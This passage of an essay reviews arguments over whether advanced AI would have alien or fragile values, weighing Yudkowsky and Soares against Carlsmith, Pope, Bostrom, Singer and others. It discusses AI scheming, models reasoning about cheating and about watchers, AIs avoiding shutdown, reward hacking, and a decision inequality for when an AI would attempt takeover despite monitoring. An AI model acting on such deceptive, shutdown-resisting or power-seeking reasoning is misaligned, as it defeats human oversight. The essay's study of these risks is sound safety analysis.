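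The monkeys show that one outcome can be likelier than another and still be very unlikely, but they are a poor model of training because they never improve. Training corrects a network after every error, and language models learned to write passable blank verse this way. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training scores the verse and not the motives. This argument is much better than the one from the size of the space, and it depends on whether rewarding a behaviour tends to produce the matching motive.

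### Natural selection and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares think human evolution shows that training a mind towards a goal does not reliably make it want that goal. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It produced people who want sex, sweet food and the company of their children, but hardly anyone who wants to maximise the number of copies of their genes. For most of human history this difference scarcely mattered, because people who pursued sex and calories usually had children. Condoms and ice cream now let people satisfy the same desires without passing on more of their genes.

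On this view, developers who reward an AI for helping people will get an AI that wants various things that went along with helping people during training. More powerful technology will then let the AI get those things without helping people, just as condoms let humans have sex without reproducing. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the book's website, justifies the comparison with evolution on the grounds that natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, both work blindly on the inside of a system to produce a required behaviour on the outside.

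*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* again replies that developers are more like dog breeders, since they choose the goal. Pope (2023) makes a more fundamental objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Two kinds of learning produced human behaviour, one inside the other. Natural selection slowly adjusted the genes, which build a brain and determine much of what it finds rewarding. Each brain then learned over its lifetime, and most of what it learned was lost when it died.

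A hunter 50,000 years ago and a person today who uses condoms started with nearly the same genes but learned from very different lives. In machine learning terms, they are separate training runs. Supporting the fear about AI would require a case in which a system learned in one environment and began to behave badly after moving to another. The person today learned in the new environment from the beginning and turned out differently from the hunter.

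Pope is right that the hunter and the accountant are different people, but some tastes do carry over when one person's environment changes. An islander who first eats ice cream at forty will probably like it, because natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar and fat long before ice cream existed. The human case therefore still shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that wants another. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in AI, because developers adjust the same network whose behaviour they are judging, while natural selection could only adjust the genes of later generations.

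Pope goes further and thinks people forecasting AI should stop citing evolution, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this company's safety record. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, because the mechanism behind a past case never applies exactly to a new one. This objection seems fair, since people can learn from a case with a different mechanism, though they should learn less from it.

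### What an AI knows before anyone rewards it

Carlsmith points out another difference between evolution and AI training. Natural selection could not have made early humans aim at spreading their genes, because no human had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. It had to rely on appetites that usually led to the same result. A language model, by contrast, acquires concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in pretraining, before developers start rewarding it for being honest or harmless. Training can therefore build the motive developers want from a concept the model already has.

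Having the concept of a motive doesn't guarantee having the motive. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a mind can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. Carlsmith accepts this, and claims only that acquiring such concepts early makes human-like motives more likely.

An AI's familiarity with honesty makes it more likely to learn to value honesty in training, but how much more likely depends on which other motives would earn the same reward. An AI could score well for honesty by valuing it or, like the flatterers Hendrycks worries about, by wanting to say whatever its graders will believe. Both motives use human concepts, so familiarity with honesty doesn't determine which one training will produce. But it does suggest that a dangerous motive might be one people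 would recognise, such as a wish to please the graders, rather than one we have no word for.

### What present AIs show

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on AI and have been told by critics that their work will destroy the world, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Carlsmith looks at the evidence from existing systems and finds it more encouraging than the book's argument would suggest. Fairly simple training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, even when users ask for things unlike anything in the training. He thinks pessimists treat the evidence inconsistently. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile to users in 2023, they took it as a sign that making AIs safe is hard, but they didn't take the rarity of similar incidents since then as a sign that it is easier than they thought.

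A reader of *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before Sydney and did not learn much from it. An AI that only wanted reward would also behave well for as long as people could control it, so good behaviour now is roughly what the two expect. If a sincerely helpful AI and a reward-seeker would each behave well on 99% of supervised days, another good day does not change the odds between them. This defence is consistent, but people who accept it must rely on theory, because they cannot use the behaviour of present systems, good or bad, to support their view.

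Carlsmith thinks people could already have checked at least one of the theory's predictions. In a December 2025 talk he said that AIs were plausibly close to being capable of systematic scheming, meaning deceiving people about their aims to gain power later. Yet nobody had caught one reasoning that it was an alien, that its favourite world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore scheme to take over. The misbehaving AIs he knew of mostly had recognisable aims, such as finishing the task, protecting someone from harm or avoiding shutdown. He added that this could change within months.

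Carlsmith also gave an example that points the other way. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, published a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The model kept repeating phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade", and worried about "watchers" who might be analysing it. Carlsmith says the transcript gives him the feeling of an alien mind that might betray you, though he is unsure how to interpret it. Strange wording is not always a sign of strange motives, since a doctor's handwritten notes can be just as unreadable, but it does make the motives harder to check.

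He finds it quite plausible that present AIs have alien motives, to the extent that they have motives at all, and that more powerful AIs made in similar ways will have them too. He mainly disagrees with the claim that this would bring catastrophe.

### The fragility of value

That claim comes from an older argument that an AI's values need only be slightly wrong, not alien, to be disastrous. In the usual example, developers give an AI every human value except a dislike of boredom.

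Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that people care about only two things, pleasure and variety, and that an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between them. If it spends $h$ units on pleasure and $v$ on variety, the true value of the result is

$$U = \sqrt{h\,v}$$

so that each is worth little without the other. The AI shares the human concern for pleasure but has no concern for variety. It starts from a world in which people have divided the resources equally.

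| Units on pleasure | Units on variety | True value if each needs the other | True value if the two simply add up, (*h* + *v*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 51 | 49 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 43.3 | 50 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The harm from a flaw in an AI's values grows with the AI's power, even if the flaw itself stays the same size. A weak AI that can shift only one unit does almost no damage, and its developers might reasonably conclude that its values are fine. A very powerful AI with the same flaw shifts everything. It finds the most pleasant afternoon anyone could have and gives it to everybody, over and over, for as long as the stars last.

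The last column shows that the conclusion depends on how human values combine. If pleasure and variety are added together, the missing concern doesn't reduce the total value. The conclusion also depends on the concern being entirely absent. An AI that gave variety a tenth of the weight in its own version of the formula would put 90 units into pleasure and 10 into variety, and the true value would be 30, or 60% of the best possible.

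The general form of the argument is based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Among ordinary pupils, those with the highest marks have usually learned the most, but if we consider every possible way of getting high marks, stealing the exam paper is among the most effective. Similarly, an AI's slightly wrong values might match ours on the options people normally consider, but a superintelligence would search a far larger set of options, where the two may differ. Carlsmith says this is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen, though he states it only imprecisely.

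Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies to people. Two friends have slightly different values, so by the same reasoning each would, if given unlimited power, create a world that the other found worthless. An audience member at his talk accepted this, saying that humans are all "almost exactly the same monkeys" but would start to disagree if they searched hard enough for the best thing to do. Readers who find this implausible have a reason to doubt the argument about AI, while those who accept it have a reason to fear human dictators too. The worry about AI could still be greater, because AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

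Yudkowsky no longer expects an AI to come close to human values but lack something such as a dislike of boredom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude to get that close. He expects an AI to learn rough versions of a few human values in training, and then to satisfy them most fully in ways that nobody hoped for.

### Worthless to whom?

A world can be worthless to humans and still be good for other beings. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humans, since humans replaced earlier species. According to a New York Times report, Google's co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. If a superintelligence filled the galaxy with happy minds that humans merely found odd, calling the result a catastrophe might be speciesism, which means giving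 a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on chips and have values nothing like ours. This is part of why they oppose building a superintelligence now. They argue that most possible minds have no interest in letting other kinds of mind flourish, so one that took control would probably crowd out everybody else, including any aliens it reached. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to create other conscious beings.

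Soares illustrates this with a parable about engineers who are relieved that their AI's values will be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which roughly human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are extremely complex. Nobody watches them, because the AI has no feelings and has long since taken itself apart to make room for more puppets.

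The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity or intelligence is enough to make a future valuable, but it doesn't show that a future of empty puppet shows is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares again base that claim on the range of possible minds, and the same objection applies, because developers don't choose minds at random and might train an AI to tolerate or even enjoy other kinds of mind.

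### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that values are fragile. He agrees that an AI with slightly wrong long-term aims would create a roughly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough, and that current methods cannot get those aims exactly right. He concludes that nobody should use current methods to build a "sovereign", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that people would trust to run the universe without accepting correction. Developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, copying itself out of the company's control or seizing power.

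Under Carlsmith's proposal, the AI's motives have to make it reject certain actions, rather than choose the best possible future as the fragility argument requires. A person with a firm rule against lying, for example, won't tell a lie today even if it would save her from telling five next week. She rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or to be the most honest person alive.

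Such an AI could still work towards long-term results. If its owner told it to increase a company's profits over ten years, it would plan ten years ahead, but only to follow the instruction. If he then told it to stop, it would stop for the same reason.

#### Good enough without being human

Carlsmith argues that an AI's motive for rejecting actions can be somewhat alien and still be effective, much as a program that classifies photographs can be reliable without seeing as humans do. Adding a carefully chosen pattern of faint static to a photograph of a gorilla can make such a program classify it as a school bus, a mistake no human would make. The program is clearly using something other than the human concept of a gorilla, but it still classifies most new photographs correctly, including many that are rather different from those it was trained on.

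He then imagines two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. They might differ, for instance, about what to tell a sleepwalker. If the honest AI is safe because it refuses to deceive its overseers, the schmonest AI may be safe too, as long as schmonesty also rules that out. Honest people can also disagree about what to tell a sleepwalker, and we don't normally conclude from this that one of them is dishonest.

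Strong optimisation would put more strain on the concept. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can usually still recognise cats, but if it tries to produce the most catlike image possible, small errors in the concept could lead to something bizarre. Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats. Even an AI that did search for the most schmonest action possible would not necessarily have a reason to take over the world, whereas power would be useful to an AI with almost any long-term aim.

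Carlsmith concludes that the book leaves a gap. An AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some possible situations, but catastrophe follows only if it actually meets some of those situations and responds by seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures. Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument that slightly wrong reasons for accepting correction lead to takeover, and he would like someone to attempt one.

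#### The price of taking over

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, which other reasons might outweigh. One can write the choice as a rough inequality, in which the AI attempts a takeover only if

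$$p\,G > (1-p)\,F + I$$

Here $p$ is the AI's chance of success, $G$ is how much more it would get from success than from its best peaceful option, $F$ is what it would lose by failing, and $I$ is its aversion to the act itself. With invented values of 10 for $G$, 20 for $F$ and 5 for $I$, an AI with an even chance of success would not try, because $pG$ is 5 and $(1-p)F + I$ is 15. At a 99% chance it would, because $pG$ is 9.9 and $(1-p)F + I$ is 5.2.

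While the AI's chance of success, $p$, is low, guards, monitoring and rival AIs can largely restrain it, even if its motives are quite flawed. As $p$ approaches 1, the risk of failure no longer deters the AI, and its restraint depends on its aversion to the act itself. Carlsmith is therefore much more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, and he wants people to use them for research on making the next ones safe.

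An AI that met his standard could be safe for people without sharing human commitments. It might spare a helpless patient only because its instructions required it, and it would do nothing for hens in battery cages unless somebody asked it to.

### What he concedes

Carlsmith describes several ways his proposal could fail, including one that researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI with a strong long-term aim and a rule against lying may find a way to take power without lying. In terms of the inequality, the AI only needs to find one route to which it has little aversion, and a superintelligence might have thousands of routes to choose from. This would be a problem even for an AI with perfectly human scruples, since a sufficiently clever one might find a way to take over without violating them.

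If the rule carries too little weight, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, but if it is absolute, the AI may refuse useful work because of a minute risk of breaking it. An AI's concepts could also shift as it learned more, so that its rule against lying no longer applied to the world as it understood it. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that advanced minds strongly tend to want to go their own way. If so, developers who wanted obedient minds would always be working against that tendency.

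The photograph program is a reassuring comparison partly because it isn't trying to fool anyone, whereas a scheming AI would deliberately behave well in tests. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming and thinks alien motives are one likely cause. His argument about generalisation applies only once developers have ruled out scheming in some other way. Even then, alien motives would make an AI harder to predict, and a system that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than one that sorts photographs.

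He writes that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange alien drives to reject power "seems extremely dangerous". He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but shares their alarm at having to try it. If people have to try it with early systems, he wants them to use those systems' help to move quickly to a method that doesn't depend on alien drives.

### The answers to Carlsmith

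Carlsmith thanks Soares for extensive discussion of these issues, and their views on some of them are closer than the book's title suggests. During Carlsmith's talk, a listener objected that he was caricaturing the book's side by implying that it wants a perfect dictator, and Carlsmith later added a note calling the objection fair. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the near-term aim should be an AI that accepts correction, but they expect the attempt to fail.

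One reader of *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argued that people keep to norms partly because they care what sort of person they are, so their scruples are among their main motives. Developers mostly train AIs to get results, so the reader expects an AI's strongest planning abilities to serve the task, with scruples only a superficial constraint. Such an AI would treat an order to stop as another obstacle to finishing. The reader would prefer to make keeping its overseers in control the AI's central aim, so that its planning and its scruples serve the same aim.

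Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, goes further in an interview. He thinks the only safe AGI is one that has no views about how the world should be, defers entirely to its operators, and doesn't mind if they change it or switch it off. He argues that any preference about the world, even one we share, would become distorted as the AI repeatedly improved itself, and could eventually lead it to attempt a violent takeover. He says no AI company is working on such a design. If he is right, an AGI that cared about people and animals for their own sake would be more dangerous than one that cared about nothing. But the AI he describes would do whatever its operators wanted, so everyone else's safety would depend on them.

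Other readers doubted that the AIs people built would have modest aims. Companies want agents that can act on a customer's behalf for long periods, and even if one company makes a safe AI, another may give its AI a grand long-term aim. Carlsmith doesn't address this objection because he is asking whether a careful developer could succeed, while the book's title refers to any developer.

The largest disagreement is about how far a superintelligence's circumstances would differ from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares say that present AIs only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would encounter them constantly because it would be smarter and have more options. Pope's essay mainly attacks one reason for expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which is that human abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards. He estimates that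 a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in the twenty years of a generation. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000, humans would have accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times faster than through their genes. AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to start using, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump. He accepts that AIs doing AI research could still speed up progress a great deal, but he expects safety methods mostly to keep working.

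Carlsmith would like developers to avoid the leap by never making an AI smarter and more powerful at the same time. He compares the AI to a digital copy of a human brain. An employer could get to know the person well and then give him a responsible job, but it would be reckless to also start him on an experimental intelligence drug that day. Another listener described how developers might make both changes at once anyway. In his scenario, AIs doing a company's research invent a much more capable kind of AI, which works differently from anything the safety team has studied. China has stolen the company's current model, and managers want to put a million copies of the new one in charge of research as soon as possible. Carlsmith agreed that such a change would be a great reason to worry, because methods that made the old AIs safe might not work on the new ones.

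## Whether greater intelligence would bring concern for other minds

Some people hope that intelligence would lead an AGI to care about others even if developers cannot reliably train it to. A superintelligence might work out that other minds matter, as it might work out a proof, and act on that conclusion. Or it might have to model other minds to predict them, and come to feel for them as a result. These hopes rest on different evidence, and one could be wrong even if the other is right.

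### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reason for doubting both hopes is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an AI with a superb plan for counting every grain of sand on Boracay would be highly intelligent even if counting them was pointless.

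Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including any moral facts, without gaining a new final goal from them.

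But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. Bostrom points out that an AI might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Its design might also be so strange that it had nothing we would call a belief or a desire. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and a superhuman planner could be dangerous whether or not it counts as rational.

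The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) objects that people infer stronger claims from it, such as that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, or that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection. Cooper is right that these don't follow, because showing that a combination of intelligence and motivation is possible doesn't show how likely it is. But the thesis does mean that nobody can infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will care about anyone.

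### The argument from moral truth

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. They require concern for other minds, including human ones.

Philosophers call the first step moral realism. The third depends on moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. People often confuse the two, but someone can accept an objective truth without being motivated by it. Many smokers, for example, know that smoking shortens lives. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three steps together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because an AI's good behaviour would depend on all of them.

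In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, which allows that someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

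A vote among philosophers is a reason not to rely heavily on the argument, though it cannot settle the matter. Someone who gives the argument a one-in-four chance of being right can use it to discount the danger by at most a quarter.

### Whether a superintelligence would find moral truths

The philosopher Peter Singer, best known for his work on the treatment of animals, defends the first two steps. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), he explains that he once thought moral judgements expressed attitudes or prescriptions. He now thinks it plausible that a few are true in roughly the way theorems are. His examples, taken from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, are that a moment of someone's life doesn't matter less merely because it comes later, and that one individual's interests matter no more than the similar interests of another.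 Singer thinks these are hard to deny on careful reflection, and that rational aliens could also recognise them.

Singer accepts that many moral convictions come from evolution. It easily explains, for example, why people recoil from incest between consenting adult siblings even when told that no harm came of it. It is harder to explain the conviction that strangers' interests matter as much as one's own this way. Acting on it would hardly have helped anyone leave more children, yet thinkers in many separate traditions arrived at something like it. Singer suggests that reason evolved to solve practical problems but could then be applied more widely, as it was in higher mathematics.

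But the traditions may agree for a different reason. People who live among strangers need rules that strangers will accept, and impartial rules are among the easiest to agree on. Impartiality could have spread because it was useful, whether or not it was true.

Lucas Perry, who conducted the interview, suggested afterwards that if a rational AGI arrived at the same truths, this might be evidence for Singer's view. Agreement from an AGI made by today's methods would be weak evidence, because its training text would probably include Sidgwick's books and a lot of Singer's writing. Agreement from aliens who had read neither would be much stronger evidence. Still, if people can find moral truths by thinking, a superintelligence presumably could too.

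### Whether the truths would move it

Immanuel Kant is Hume's traditional opponent on this question. According to Müller and Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Kant held that more rational beings see more clearly what is moral and are better motivated to do it. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) attributes a stronger claim to his followers, that the desires of all rational beings will eventually converge.

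A reader of that article objected that Kantians don't believe this. Kant's basic principle is that you should act only on rules you could will everyone to follow. The reader described it as a formal principle that anyone who acts is already committed to, and that doesn't direct people towards any particular goal. A Kantian superintelligence could therefore still want paperclips, but it wouldn't turn people into them, because it couldn't will that every agent be free to treat every other agent as raw material.

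But a paperclip maker might not care whether everyone could follow its rule. Singer had met much the same difficulty in the theory of his teacher, R. M. Hare, who made impartiality part of the meaning of words such as "ought". Someone who disliked the consequences could stop using those words and talk only about their own interests, and Hare's theory could not show that this was a mistake. This was one reason Singer looked for moral truths that hold however people choose to talk.

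Even then, Singer did not claim that knowing them would be enough. He imagined visiting aliens who understood why human interests deserve weight, but who loved the taste of human flesh so much that they killed and ate people anyway. He said these aliens, like us, would not be purely rational. His example is a counterexample to the third step, though he is a leading defender of the first two.

Internalists can reply that the aliens don't really judge it wrong to eat us. Dung considers a human version of the case, a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists usually grant that such a person could exist but deny that he fully means the word "wrong". If a superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that its moral judgement was not sincere,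 which, as Dung writes, "is not comforting".

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh these judgements. An AI might not be psychologically normal in this sense. An AI unmoved by morality may, by definition, fail to understand it, and so not be superintelligent in every field. But it could still be far better than people at engineering, persuasion and war, and would be no less dangerous to them.

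### A Go player that thinks about its goal

Müller and Cannon argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, whereas the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is only about skill at reaching a given goal. A system with general intelligence could also think about whether its goal was worth having.

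Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Pessimists readily suppose that it might realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that it might realise some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win. In their view, a system that can reason about its power supply should also be able to consider whether something matters more than winning.

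Häggström answers that the program could have all these thoughts without acting differently. It could correctly conclude that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or reduce the amount of happiness in the world, and still care only about Go. Like Hinton's AI mother, it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. An AI with the goal $U$ would therefore replace it with another goal $V$ only if

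$$\operatorname{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } V] > \operatorname{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U]$$

Each side is the amount of $U$ the AI expects. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to produce a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to conservation. It will keep its goal, however well it understands ecology.

Threats and bribes can reverse the result. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI tells the paperclip maker to adopt conservation as its goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and all the paperclips it can find. If the paperclip maker agrees, it will get a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. It agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

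The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't overcome its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had the final goal of making paperclips, only that of making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, and if the argument from moral truth is sound, it can't.

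Real AIs may be more like the machine Lindenfors had in mind than like a pure paperclip maker. Training leaves a language model with many tendencies, some of them conflicting, instead of a single goal. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. He suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are.

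An AI that was unsure of its values, or that wanted to do right whatever that turned out to be, would have a reason to follow a good moral argument. It might come to care about beings its developers had never considered. But it would do so because it already cared about doing right, and the same argument would not change the goal of an AI that wanted only to make paperclips.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing how an AI's goal may change as it reflects as a path, and asking where such paths can end. According to the orthogonality thesis, they can end almost anywhere, while the argument from moral truth, if sound, implies that they all end in the same place. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, with goals that start near an endpoint moving toward it. Developers would then have to give an AI initial goals close to a good endpoint. Nobody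 has observed a superintelligence reflecting on its goals, so there is no direct evidence of how many endpoints there are.

### Ethics as part of being intelligent

Peter Railton, a philosopher who thinks moral facts are part of the natural world, makes a more modest case in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He suggests that an agent may learn to notice ethically relevant features of a situation, such as who is getting hurt, by the same general methods it uses to learn everything else. Neural networks have learned much of the structure of language without anyone programming in the rules of grammar. Three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes harm. If an AI learned ethics the same way it learned everything else, developers could not easily remove the ethics without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

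Part of Railton's evidence comes from psychopaths. The research he cites finds that they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control, and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves, although films often show them as brilliant and controlled. He accepts that other manipulative people can be quite intelligent and successful. But they exploit communities that more trustworthy people maintain, and no known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games selfishly. He compares this with self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage.

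This is a good reason to expect an AGI to learn the norms of cooperation and often follow them, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about anyone who has nothing to contribute. A laboratory may share all its results with its competitors and still experiment on mice, because mice can't share results in return. The evidence from psychopaths may also apply only to human brains. A disorder can impair a person's foresight and concern for others together, but an AI could have excellent attention and foresight without ever having had any concern for others.

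Dung objects that being the best in the world at answering moral questions would not make an AI want to act on the answers. As evidence that a system's abilities don't determine its goals, he points to reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to excel at pursuing almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. (People who expect alien motives would add that a system may not even want what developers reward.) But games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. Nor do the examples from games refute Railton, who claims only that ethical and other learning may go together by default.

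### What moral truth might require

The fourth step gets the least attention, perhaps because people tend to assume that the moral truth agrees with them. Suppose a superintelligence discovers Sidgwick's principle of equal interests and acts on it. A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, usually in a crowded shed, and provides a few dinners. The AI would have to weigh those six weeks against the difference it makes to people to eat chicken instead of lentils. It might well conclude that most meat-eating is indefensible. Its ethical commitment would then require it to reject a cultural one, since nearly every human society eats meat and many people regard doing so as part of their religion or their idea of hospitality.

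How a superintelligence that objected to animal farming would act depends on which other moral claims are true. If people have a right to make their own moral mistakes, it might argue with them, refuse to design slaughterhouses, or invent a better substitute for chicken. If only total wellbeing matters, it might close the farms by force, which would be good on some ethical views but unsafe for humans.

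Singer (2015) writes in *Doing the Most Good* that, in judging the risk from AI, whether it would be friendly to humans matters less than whether it would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including itself. He thinks that if another form of conscious intelligent life replaced humans, that would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

Häggström discusses a more extreme possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If pleasure and suffering are all that matter, a superintelligence might have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so it would replace them. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way, which would be ample for them, and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to produce pleasure. But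 an AI that was certain of the theory would have no reason to leave humans even one galaxy.

According to an article published by Oxford University Press, a superintelligence could reliably look after people only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer, and so it would have to be a rational agent. But if Kantians are right that rational agents converge on the same values, such an AI might converge on values that give humans no weight. Trying to make AI friendly could then leave people worse off than building a less reflective machine. This is speculative, but moral realism does not rule it out.

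### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has suggested a way an AI could come to care about other minds that does not depend on moral truths. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that companies should try to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He also mentioned mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals. He thinks such empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he considers the most efficient way to do it.

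Suppose an AI has internal machinery that registers its own setbacks as bad and prompts it to fix them. When it has to predict what a man will do after his business fails, the most efficient method may be to run his situation through that machinery. If the AI then registers his setback as bad too, it has at least some motive to help him.

Sutskever claimed that an efficient design would give developers a head start in building AI that cares for sentient life, but he told Patel that such care still "needs to be achieved".

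### Mirror neurons and other people's pain

Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma discovered mirror neurons in the early 1990s while recording from single cells in macaque brains. Some cells fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched someone else do so. But those cells responded to grasping, not suffering. The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok has argued that mirror neurons may not even be necessary for understanding actions, since people can understand many actions they cannot perform.

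Brain scans provide evidence closer to Sutskever's claim. In 2004 a team led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer scanned women while either they or their partners received a painful shock to the hand. Some brain areas associated with the unpleasantness of pain responded in both cases, while areas that register the physical sensation responded only to the woman's own shock. So people seem to use some of the same machinery for their own pain and for that of someone they love. In a second experiment, published in 2006, men's brains responded much less to the pain of a person who had treated them unfairly in a game. The response of the shared machinery therefore depended on what the men thought of the person in pain. An AI that regarded humans as rivals might likewise respond less to their pain.

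### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. Even affective empathy need not lead to help. A passenger upset by a baby's crying may comfort the baby or move to another carriage.

Psychopaths are the standard example of people who understand others much better than they care about them. Many can read other people well enough to charm and deceive them, but react weakly to their distress. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders short films of hands touching each other lovingly or painfully. Brain areas active in a person's own movements, sensations and emotions responded less in these men than in a comparison group. When the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films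 were feeling, most of the difference disappeared. The study was small, but it is a serious problem for the hope that shared circuits bring concern, because these men apparently had the circuits and could use them when asked, but ordinarily didn't.

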